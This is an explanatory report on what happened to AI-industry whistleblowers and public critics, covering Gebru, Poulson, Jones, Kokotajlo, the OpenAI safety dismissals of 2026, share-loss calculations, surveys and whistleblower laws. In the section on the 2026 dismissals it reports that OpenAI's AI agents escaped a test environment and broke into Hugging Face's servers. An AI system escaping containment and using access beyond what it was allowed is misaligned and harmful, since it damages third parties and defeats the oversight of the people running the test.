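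Four years after his plea deal, Drake was still working in an Apple store and shut out of jobs in or near government, according to Government Executive's *NSA Whistleblower Describes Ongoing Anguish* (2015). He told an audience on Capitol Hill that he was still trying to rebuild his life.

Drake's case is not typical of intelligence staff who report wrongdoing, because very few of them face charges under the Espionage Act. The prosecution would have damaged his job prospects in almost any field. It also makes the effects of his internal reports impossible to separate from those of speaking to a journalist. Edirisinghe and colleagues note that military settings can give whistleblowers more formal protection than other workplaces, even though coworkers may see reporting as a betrayal.

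Losing a clearance is a different kind of obstacle from repeated rejection. A whistleblower whom several companies have turned down can keep applying and may eventually find a manager who doesn't care about the report. Even if Drake had found such a manager at an intelligence contractor, he could not have taken a job that required a clearance.

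## What happened to AI workers who spoke up

Nobody has yet followed a group of whistleblowers in AI research over time. The evidence consists of accounts of individual careers, drawn from news reports, lawsuits and public posts.

News reports tend to call everyone in these cases a whistleblower, while employers sometimes call the same person a disgruntled employee, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out. Some of them meet Near and Miceli's definition of a whistleblower. Others are public critics who revealed no wrongdoing, or employees who lost their jobs in a dispute that may have been unrelated to any report of wrongdoing.

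### Gebru, Mitchell and Poulson at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, Google had held up the team for more than three years as an example of how to handle the ethical problems of its technology.

In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the type of system behind chatbots. Senior managers told her to retract it or remove the Google employees' names from it, according to *Timnit Gebru*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies. She complained about this demand in an email to an internal group for women and their allies. She also asked for legal advice on whistleblower protection 48 hours before she lost her job, according to IFOW's *Timnit Gebru, Google, and institutional discrimination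 in AI* (2021).

Google and Gebru disagree about how her job ended that December. Gebru said Google fired her over the email. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had said she would leave if the company did not meet her demands about the paper, and that it had accepted "her decision to resign". Dean also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. Google also objected to the email, calling it "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", according to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

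Gebru lost a senior post at one of the world's largest AI employers. She then founded a research institute, DAIR, with more than $3.7 million in funding.

She is a borderline whistleblower. Her paper examined a technology and did not accuse Google of anything. Her complaint that managers were suppressing research comes closer to the definition, because she objected to a practice she considered illegitimate and some of the people who heard her could have reversed it.

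Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. She had publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru and had reportedly used a program to search her own work messages for evidence of discrimination against her. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. She later became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mitchell was a public critic, but she would also count as a whistleblower only if she had taken her evidence to someone who could act on it, and Google dismissed her before that became clear.

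Jack Poulson's case fits the definition better. He was a senior research scientist at Google in August 2018, when journalists revealed that the company was secretly building a censored search app for China, code-named Dragonfly. The Intercept (2018) reported that Poulson raised concerns with his managers and then resigned. He also wrote to US senators about the project. Google described Dragonfly as exploratory and said it was not close to launching a search engine in China. It later ended the project after many other employees protested.

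Poulson gave up a senior job, though Google did not push him out. He now runs Tech Inquiry, a non-profit he founded, according to AIWI's *Jack Poulson*. Tech Inquiry researches technology companies' dealings with governments, and one of its reports described Microsoft's part in a military drone programme, according to IOL's *Meet the former Google employee, who is connecting the dots*. The press had exposed Dragonfly before Poulson spoke, but as a former employee he still reported a practice he thought immoral to legislators who could question Google about it.

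### Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He told Microsoft first, then wrote to members of Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, in early 2024, which makes him a whistleblower on any reading of the definition.

Jones said Microsoft's lawyers had told him to delete an open letter he had posted online. Microsoft said it had internal channels for employees' concerns. The company never took the product off the market but updated some of its safety features, according to AIWI.

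Jones was still working at Microsoft in March 2026. He may have lost very little, but a profile listing his employer would not show whether he had missed promotions or lost friends at work.

### Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and said publicly that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In May he revealed that OpenAI had asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company, and that by refusing he had put at risk shares he had already earned. The shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million.

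According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares. He apologised and said he had not known about the threat to take them back, although Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI then told former employees that it had not cancelled any shares and would not.

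Kokotajlo kept his shares, according to OpenAI, though some accounts still say he gave up $2 million. He was prepared to give it up, and for about a month he had reason to think he had. He did lose his salary and any shares he would have earned by staying. He is now executive director of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. His disclosure of the agreements fits the definition of whistleblowing, because he was a former employee revealing a practice that many people considered illegitimate and that OpenAI then abandoned.

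In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting channels, accept open criticism and not retaliate against staff who disclosed risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

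Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted at the time that the letter called management reckless but gave few details. The signatories' answer, quoted in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, was that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Even so, signing the letter was mostly public criticism. The people who filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission the following month about OpenAI's agreements were whistleblowers in the full sense, but they have not been publicly named.

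Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names.

| Signatory | Employment in June 2024 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Had left OpenAI in April | Executive director, AI Futures Project |
| William Saunders | Had left OpenAI in February | Anthropic |
| Jacob Hilton | Had left OpenAI | Executive director, Alignment Research Center |
| Daniel Ziegler | Had left OpenAI in 2021 | Anthropic |
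| Carroll Wainwright | Left OpenAI that month | Technical job at an undisclosed organisation |
| Ramana Kumar | Had left Google DeepMind | Employer unknown; leads an open-source software project |
| Neel Nanda | At Google DeepMind | Leads a research team there |

Five of the seven have prominent jobs in AI safety or at leading companies. Two of them work for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, so at least one major employer is willing to hire people who signed.

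But the letter was a weak test of whether the companies would retaliate, because six of the seven named signatories had already left the company they were criticising or left it that month, so they had no job there to lose. Nanda was the only named signatory who stayed at one of the two companies. Four of the six anonymous signatories still worked at OpenAI and had the most to lose, but what happened to them is not publicly known.

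### Aschenbrenner and Balaji

OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, which was trying to find ways to control far more capable AI systems. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, wrote that it was not clear what the two had leaked.

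In a podcast two months later, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and had sent it to board members. He said the supposed leak was a planning document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after taking out anything sensitive. OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal and disputed other parts of his account.

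If Aschenbrenner is right, he was an internal whistleblower who suffered retaliation. If OpenAI is right, he broke its confidentiality rules, though he may still have been a whistleblower whose report had nothing to do with his dismissal. His career soon recovered. He published a widely read series of essays on the future of AI and set up an investment fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

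Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, said publicly in October 2024 that the company had broken copyright law by using protected material to train ChatGPT (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes him as a whistleblower. That description is accurate whether or not courts agree with him, because he was a former employee disclosing a practice he believed was illegal. OpenAI maintains that training on publicly available material is fair use.

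Balaji had left OpenAI before he spoke up, so he had no job there to lose. He died in November 2024. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, which his parents dispute. Neither the ruling nor the dispute is evidence of what part, if any, his disclosure played in his death.

### Dismissals and resignations in 2026

Two disputes that became public in the first half of 2026 appear to have ended very differently for the people involved. Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy at OpenAI, opposed the company's plan to let ChatGPT produce sexual content. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, reportedly citing sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). On these facts she is a dismissed employee rather than a whistleblower,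 because arguing against a planned product is internal disagreement.

Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the company the following June. Kim says xAI fired him for complaining repeatedly that it was neglecting safety in its chatbot, Grok. His concerns included the risk that Grok would encourage discrimination or help people obtain information about weapons of mass destruction, according to Sizov's (2026) Ukrainian report on the lawsuit. If Kim complained as he says, he was probably an internal whistleblower, but his court filing gives only his side. He now heads an AI safety think tank (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

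The most disputed case of the year is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which became public on 1 October. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak and Balesni worked on the company's investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

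All three had also posted about the dangers of AI in the weeks before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 per cent. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what they had done (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

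Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* describes a separate dispute for each of them. Korbak said elsewhere that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed.

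Wang's dispute was about an executive's email. She had received access to it for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove that access after she asked it to. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three say they were doing their normal work and were not reporting wrongdoing. They also deny being the source of a news article about OpenAI's models. They are therefore best described as dismissed employees who have since become public critics. They may still have been punished for their views, as Balesni believes.

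Public criticism alone does not convincingly explain the dismissals, because 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development and the company dismissed three people. Close work with outsiders is a better explanation for the dismissals of Korbak and Balesni, and it resembles what Aschenbrenner described two years earlier, but it fits Wang's case less well. By 9 October, OpenAI had published no evidence to distinguish these explanations from real misconduct. The dismissals are also too recent to show how they will affect the three researchers' careers.

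Other AI workers resigned publicly without accusing their employer of anything specific. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior departures of this kind from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a week. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a researcher describes spending months asking senior people to take a stand against government pressure on AI companies, which nearly all of them declined to do.

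These three are public critics who chose when to leave and could prepare for it. Even if they all find good jobs, that will be weak evidence about the prospects of someone fired without warning.

### How far the good outcomes can be trusted

In March 2026 AIWI published a collection of six named and 16 anonymous cases. The named cases are Gebru, Poulson, Jones, Kokotajlo (with the other signatories of the letter), Frances Haugen of Facebook and Lukasz Krupski of Tesla. AIWI concluded that individual outcomes vary but are "not universally negative", and that many whistleblowers have founded non-profits or continued to work in the field.

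That is true, but one good outcome would be enough to make it true. Someone deciding whether to report needs to know how many people do badly, and AIWI's tally of the six is weak evidence for that. Three founded organisations, one stayed with the employer, and one won in court but cannot find work, which leaves one person unaccounted for. That person must be either Haugen or Kokotajlo. Both have had prominent public careers since, so the missing outcome is probably not a bad one.

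Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla in Norway, cannot find work. He said the company put him under surveillance and punished him. He brought two legal cases and won both, but received only about £10,000 in compensation.

One of the six AI whistleblowers (17 per cent) could not find work. Even if the six were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 64 per cent.

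AIWI started with more than 70 cases from AI and technology companies and published 22, which are not a random sample. All six named cases led to some change at the company, which suggests that people whose reports changed nothing are missing. But AIWI also left out Mitchell and Aschenbrenner, who both found prominent work after their dismissals, and this makes career outcomes look worse. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to review their case studies but did not contact the companies.

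The named people also had unusual advantages. Gebru was already well known for a 2018 study of facial recognition, and her reputation could attract donors. A contractor who labels training data for a chatbot would have little chance of raising $3.7 million after reporting the same company. Relying on famous cases therefore makes outcomes for AI workers look better than they are, much as drawing samples from support groups makes whistleblowers' outcomes look worse.

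Founding an organisation may be what the person most wanted to do, or the option left after companies no longer wanted to hire them. The same ambiguity applies to the self-employed people in Dey and colleagues' study. AIWI records what people do now, but not what they earn, which jobs they failed to get, or how they and their families coped in between.

Poulson left Google in 2018 and Gebru in 2020, long enough ago to say that both have rebuilt their working lives. Kokotajlo left OpenAI only in 2024, which is too recent to judge his long-term outcome. All three left during a boom in AI hiring and in donations to AI safety, which made starting again easier than it might be in a downturn.

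The most important gap in the public record of AI whistleblowers is people whose cases never became public. Suppose a junior researcher tells her manager that the company misreported a safety test, gets a poor review, and leaves to write software for a bank. No journalist covers the case, and her online profile shows an ordinary job change. There could be 50 people like her, and the public record would include none of them.

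Speaking out against a leading AI company does not automatically shut someone out of the whole field. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton all found or kept responsible work in AI safety. Their cases do not show how large a risk an unknown employee takes by speaking out.

### Why anonymous sources are hard to follow

AIWI believes that more AI workers now speak up anonymously. It tracked 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and judged that 16 concerned AI safety, more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. The trend is plausible, but this comparison doesn't prove it because AIWI has not published a count of anonymous cases for earlier years.

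Each of the 16 cases is also a news story rather than a person. One story in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* has a single source, while another has more than 30, all current or former xAI workers who described users' requests for child sexual abuse material. Seven of the stories concern OpenAI and six concern xAI, though AIWI gives the figures as six and five in its own summary.

Some of the sources were not whistleblowers. They include a former Pentagon contracting official who questioned a contract with xAI but never worked for the company, and the leaders of non-profits that OpenAI had subpoenaed. In other stories, insiders described delays, such as those to OpenAI's data centres, which need not involve wrongdoing.

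AIWI describes what each story led to, such as a police raid on xAI's offices or a change in Meta's rules for chatbots. It does not report what happened to the sources. That would be very hard to do, because following a person's career requires knowing their name, and publishing the outcome might reveal who they are.

Public cases leave out both good and bad outcomes. In an invented example, 100 AI workers speak to journalists anonymously. Their employers identify five and dismiss them, and those five go public. Another 15 are dismissed because a manager suspects them, but the stated reason is poor performance, and they cannot complain of retaliation without admitting that they were the source. The other 80 carry on as before. The public cases would show five sources, all dismissed, when the true rate of dismissal is 20 per cent and 15 of the 20 people dismissed are missing from the public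 record.

Employers can also suspect the wrong person. OpenAI has reportedly used a version of ChatGPT to work out which staff had access to leaked information, but many people may have seen the same document. Studies of whistleblowers would not include an employee who lost a job over somebody else's leak.

In *How to Stay Healthy and Well When an AI Frontier Lab Doesn't Like You*, an anonymous writer who does not name the company describes living on savings, with no income and no shares to sell. Several large law firms turned the writer down, apparently because a company executive had already consulted them, which created a conflict of interest. If the account is accurate, the writer suffered a serious loss of a kind that hardly appears in the named cases. But because the writer and company are unnamed, nobody can check the account with the law firms, get the employer's response or find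 out whether the writer has worked since.

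## Whether AI research would make the costs higher

There are too few public cases to show whether AI workers lose more by reporting than other whistleblowers do. They might lose more because few companies do frontier work and their staff tend to know one another. Much of the pay also comes in shares that an employee can lose, employers guard information closely, and some staff need an employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. Each of these points is at least partly true, though some of the same features can also help a whistleblower.

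### Few employers for frontier work

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose models. On its campaign page *AI Companies*, AIWI asks six of them to publish their whistleblowing policies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. AIWI's survey of their staff covers Microsoft instead of Mistral. Neither list includes a Chinese company.

A researcher who leaves one of these companies on bad terms has six others to apply to. If each would normally have a 30 per cent chance of making her an offer, as in the earlier hiring example, her chance of at least one offer is 88 per cent. That chance falls to 66 per cent if three of the six refuse her because of her report.

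Researchers who will accept other AI work have many more possible employers. Transformer refers to a list of the top 50 AI companies, about two thirds of them in California, and many ordinary firms also hire people who can build AI systems. So most researchers who lost frontier work could still earn a good living. But those who study how the largest models behave may not be able to continue that research without a frontier company's computers and unreleased models.

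People move between the leading AI companies, and two of the Right to Warn signatories from OpenAI now work at Anthropic. But these two cases don't show how often people make such moves, and even a reliable rate for all staff could overstate a known whistleblower's chances.

### Colleagues at other companies

Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, estimated in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a few thousand people worldwide were in a position to notice the most serious problems with AI systems. In a group of that size, many people will have shared an employer, written a paper together or taken money from the same donors. Researchers who change companies also bring their opinions about former colleagues with them.

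The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, described how such connections can hurt someone. In 2022 he was one of OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4 before its release. He thought its safety measures were weak, asked friends in AI safety for advice and then spoke to a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI removed him from the programme for talking to outsiders.

Labenz had also begun helping METR, the independent evaluator, which had its own access to the model. He says OpenAI told him it could not stop METR from working with him, but would consider whom METR worked with when deciding whether to renew METR's access. Labenz did not depend on OpenAI for income, and this is only his account. If that account is accurate, OpenAI gave METR a practical reason to avoid him even if everyone at METR thought he was right.

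A close community can also support a whistleblower. Many people in AI safety think warning about risks is part of the job, so a researcher who reports a hidden test failure may gain the respect of the people who decide on grants and jobs. She would probably get less sympathy for reporting that a respected safety institute had misused a donor's money.

### Pay in shares

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that they earn in stages over several years, a process called vesting. Employees who leave for any reason normally lose their unvested shares. Transformer reports that most OpenAI staff work "at will", meaning the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and that being dismissed could cost them large future payouts.

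The amounts can be very large. On the podcast, Labenz and Koch mentioned a $1.5 million bonus spread over 18 months and a $120 million offer from Meta. These were passing remarks about the top of the market in 2025, so they are a poor guide to what most staff earn.

Employees usually expect to keep vested shares, but Daniel Kokotajlo discovered that OpenAI's exit terms in 2024 put even those at risk. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that the terms would have barred former staff from criticising the company indefinitely, even if they relied on public facts. AIWI cites an online post according to which more than 500 former employees had signed such agreements and only five had publicly confirmed their release. The others may no longer be bound, since OpenAI promised not to enforce the terms and most people have no reason to announce their release.

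OpenAI has since removed the condition, according to The Information. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law still allows another AI company to propose a similar one.

Vested shares in a private company can also be hard to sell. They don't trade on a stock exchange, so the owner may have to wait until the company arranges or permits a sale. A former employee whose shares are valued in the millions could therefore still be unable to pay a lawyer.

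However, people give up unvested shares whenever they change jobs, and a new employer may offer shares to replace them. Reporting therefore costs a researcher only the shares that she would have received if she had not reported and that she cannot replace.

### Lost shares against an 8.6 per cent income loss

The earlier study of False Claims Act suits used neighbourhood incomes to estimate a loss of 8.6 per cent of income over ten years. A hypothetical example shows how that loss compares with losing shares.

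Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $300,000 and has $1.2 million in unvested shares, half of which vest after one year and half after two. After that, she would receive new shares worth $600,000 a year if she stayed. She reports wrongdoing, loses her job and immediately finds another that pays a salary 8.6 per cent below what she would have earned. The share price doesn't change, and future money is discounted at 3 per cent a year.

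Her salary loss is $25,800 a year, or about $220,000 in today's money over ten years. The unvested shares are worth about $1.15 million today. If her new employer replaces a fraction *r* of them, and gives her normal grants after the first two years, then:

*total loss = $220,000 + (1 − r) × $1,150,000*

The two losses are equal when *r* is about 0.81. Below that, the lost shares cost her more than ten years of reduced salary.

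| Shares from later employers | Loss on shares | Total loss over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All unvested shares replaced | None | $220,000 |
| Half replaced, then normal grants | $570,000 | $790,000 |
| None for two years, then normal grants | $1.15 million | $1.37 million |
| None for ten years | $5.12 million | $5.34 million |

Her loss depends mainly on whether another company that pays in shares will hire her. If one does on good terms, her loss is modest compared with her pay. If she spends the decade at a university or a non-profit, her largest loss is the future share grants she misses, even if her salary there is only 8.6 per cent lower.

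The loss also depends on the share price. If the old company's shares later fell by 81 per cent, the forfeited shares would be worth about as much as the salary lost over ten years. If they tripled, forfeiting them would cost about $3.4 million. A year without work would cost another $300,000 in salary, more than the ten-year salary loss.

A junior employee with a salary of $150,000 and $100,000 in unvested shares would lose about $110,000 over ten years from the salary reduction and about $96,000 from the shares. A contractor with no shares would lose only pay, but might run out of money sooner.

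### Contracts and leak investigations

Confidentiality agreements can discourage people from reporting even when a court would refuse to enforce them, because an employee who might win a lawsuit still faces the threat of one. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, says that companies in most places can still deter most kinds of whistleblowing with broad agreements, even if that isn't their aim.

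Evidence from other industries suggests that these contracts keep people quiet. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr examined millions of workers' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor. California, New Jersey and Illinois had passed laws that stopped employers from using such agreements to hide illegal conduct. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that mentions of harassment then rose by 24 per cent, average employer ratings fell by about 6 per cent, and reviewers became less likely to hide details about themselves.

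Posting a review is much less risky than reporting a frontier AI company to a regulator, so these percentages can't predict how many more AI workers would speak up. Also, California's law already applies to many of them.

Secrecy inside AI companies can make a whistleblower as easy to identify as someone on a small team, because few people know about each project. Labenz mentioned a former OpenAI employee who wrote that he often could not tell the person next to him what he was working on.

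Staff may also be unsure whom they can talk to. In late September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two colleagues (2026), reports that one of the researchers, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI disputed the researchers' version of events. The researchers feared that the company's statements about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

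AI companies have secrets worth protecting. Foreign governments and competitors want their models, and LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company steal a rival's methods by hiring away one employee. Since 2016, a narrower American law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

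The immunity is little help to someone who isn't sure anything is wrong. A researcher who sees a model behave strangely may want to ask an expert at another company whether it matters, but the immunity doesn't cover that conversation. AIWI's Third Opinion service puts anonymous questions to outside experts without including confidential information.

### Visas

Foreign staff can face a much tighter deadline. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa, the main employer-sponsored visa for skilled jobs, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A retaliation claim may take years, so the worker could win compensation long after the dismissal had forced their family to leave the country.

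A senior researcher on a work visa may find a new sponsor within days, and permanent residents don't need one. The risk is greatest for a recent graduate whose only good reference would come from the manager she reported. There seems to be no public count of frontier AI staff in that position, and the named cases don't show how often people have stayed quiet because of their visas.

### Why the costs could be lower

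AI researchers have skills that many employers want, which could protect them better than most laws. Managers know that a leading researcher they dismiss may join a competitor. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Few nurses or bank clerks could put that kind of pressure on an employer. Still, hundreds of people asking together for a change of policy are safer than one person accusing a named executive of lying about a test.

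Rivals have reasons to hire a critic. They gain a skilled researcher, and a company that advertises its caution can also show that people who left a competitor over safety chose to join it. But its managers may wonder whether she would report them next, a concern the business students in the sprinkler experiment seem to have had. Her former employer may also be an important customer or partner of the new one.

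Researchers can also stay in the field by joining a non-profit institute, and several people from the public cases now lead one. A researcher who made this move could have useful work and respected colleagues but far less money. The researcher in the example above would be close to the bottom row of the table.

Some AI staff are also much richer than the whistleblowers in earlier studies. A researcher who has already sold shares and has $2 million left after tax could spend $100,000 a year for 20 years, ignoring inflation and investment returns. She can afford a lawyer and doesn't have to take the first job she is offered. This protection comes from having already sold the shares. Kokotajlo still had most of his family's wealth in shares he stood to lose.

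Legal help is also available, although that can change. Koch said Tyler Shultz, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, had to put up about $400,000 for legal costs. AIWI's *LASST* describes a fund that gives grants for the legal expenses of AI safety whistleblowers. It is open to employees, contractors, and supporters such as journalists and relatives, if the legal issues are US-based. But Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, lists the same fund as inactive, so anyone counting on a grant would need to confirm the fund's status before taking on legal costs.

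The public is likely to sympathise with someone who reports a safety problem. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Sympathy can bring donations and press coverage, and it can make a company back down, as OpenAI did over Kokotajlo's shares. But it doesn't necessarily lead to a job. AIWI says all six of its named cases attracted public support, but one of the six, the former Tesla employee Lukasz Krupski, cannot find work.

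### Who has the most to lose

These advantages mostly go to the same people. A senior researcher with well-known papers may have offers from rivals, money from earlier share sales and friends who can introduce her to donors. She may also have millions in unvested shares, so she could lose far more money than a junior colleague, but the loss is less likely to leave her unable to pay the rent.

Junior researchers have fewer shares to lose, but they depend more on references, and few people outside the company know whether their work is good. They may also underestimate how hard it is to judge a risk. Koch said a senior member of one company's safety staff rated this difficulty as an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. He cautioned that the difference might be due to his small sample.

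Contractors may lack both the wealth of senior staff and the legal protection of employees. Someone who labels training data may learn that a chatbot is producing illegal material, but if they report it, their agency could stop offering them shifts. Companies can also refuse future access to the outside evaluators who test them, and Koch believed it was unclear whether these evaluators could use the companies' internal reporting systems.

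The risk also depends on where a researcher works. A researcher near San Francisco can change employers without moving house, and California has comparatively strong whistleblower laws. A researcher in a city with only one AI laboratory may have to move, and their partner could lose a job too. European staff have broader legal protection but usually fewer frontier employers nearby. Someone with a secure university post may risk very little by reporting a company that gives them occasional consulting work.

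### What insiders expect

Most of the evidence on what AI workers fear comes from AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protection. By August 2025 it had interviewed 170 AI governance researchers "and some insiders", in Koch's words. Governance researchers study how to oversee AI and may never have worked at a frontier company, so the interviews are not a sample of AI employees.

AIWI also ran an anonymous survey of insiders. Koch reported these results on the podcast:

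- 55 per cent worked at a company that said it had a whistleblowing policy but did not know the policy existed.
- About half had low confidence in their own ability to judge risks.
- More than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None were confident that the government would understand their report or act on it.

At least 11 people must have responded to give a result of 55 per cent. If only 11 did, the true share could be anywhere from 23 to 83 per cent. A larger sample would narrow that range but would not remove the bias, because AIWI sent the survey through its own network, which probably reached people who were already worried.

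The comments suggest that staff expect informal retaliation more than dismissal. One person expected that using the official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if someone took training on internal whistleblowing. If so, an employee could attract suspicion before deciding whether to report anything.

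A later survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, put more emphasis on careers and money. It found that 82 per cent of the AI workers it surveyed had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking seemed professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 42 per cent of those asked why they stayed silent feared blacklisting and 40 per cent feared losing shares.

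This covers much more than whistleblowing, because someone who doubts a product's accuracy and says nothing in a meeting may have seen no wrongdoing. "AI workers" can also include people with little connection to the frontier companies. Still, this suggests that people worry about their shares nearly as much as about being blacklisted.

Staff's fears are not evidence of how employers behave, because staff may be thinking of a few famous dismissals and overlooking managers who quietly fixed a problem. But people who expect the worst may stay silent, as with the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, so the public cases may understate the harm that whistleblowers face.

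AIWI is working with Coventry University on a further survey of staff at six companies and plans to publish a report. To check that respondents work in AI without learning who they are, AIWI asks questions that only an insider should be able to answer.

### What the law could repair

No single law protects all AI whistleblowers. The main laws and proposals were at different stages in December 2026.

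| Law | Status | What it offers staff | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | Protection for reporting any breach of law to the government or internally | Dangers that break no law |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Protection for reporting catastrophic risks | Smaller dangers; most staff |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Legal safety duties whose breach they could report | Mainly sets duties for companies |
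| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force; due to cover the AI Act from August 2026 | Protection for reporting breaches of EU law | Dangers that break no EU law |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Protection for reporting serious dangers even if legal | Not yet law |

LawAI considers section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for frontier AI staff. It grows more useful as AI safety duties become law. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents, so an employee who reveals that a company hid one is now reporting a violation of the law.

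SB 53's own whistleblower protection is narrow. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Earlier summaries give 100 people because they describe the bill before it passed. The protection applies to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who discovers the same danger may have to rely on section 1102.5.

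New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the news site The Paypers (November 2026). Separate employment laws in New York and Illinois already protect employees who report some dangers, even when nobody has broken a law.

The European Union sometimes protects staff who go public, for example if the authorities fail to respond in time. In late 2025, it also launched a secure tool for reporting breaches of its AI Act, according to Transformer.

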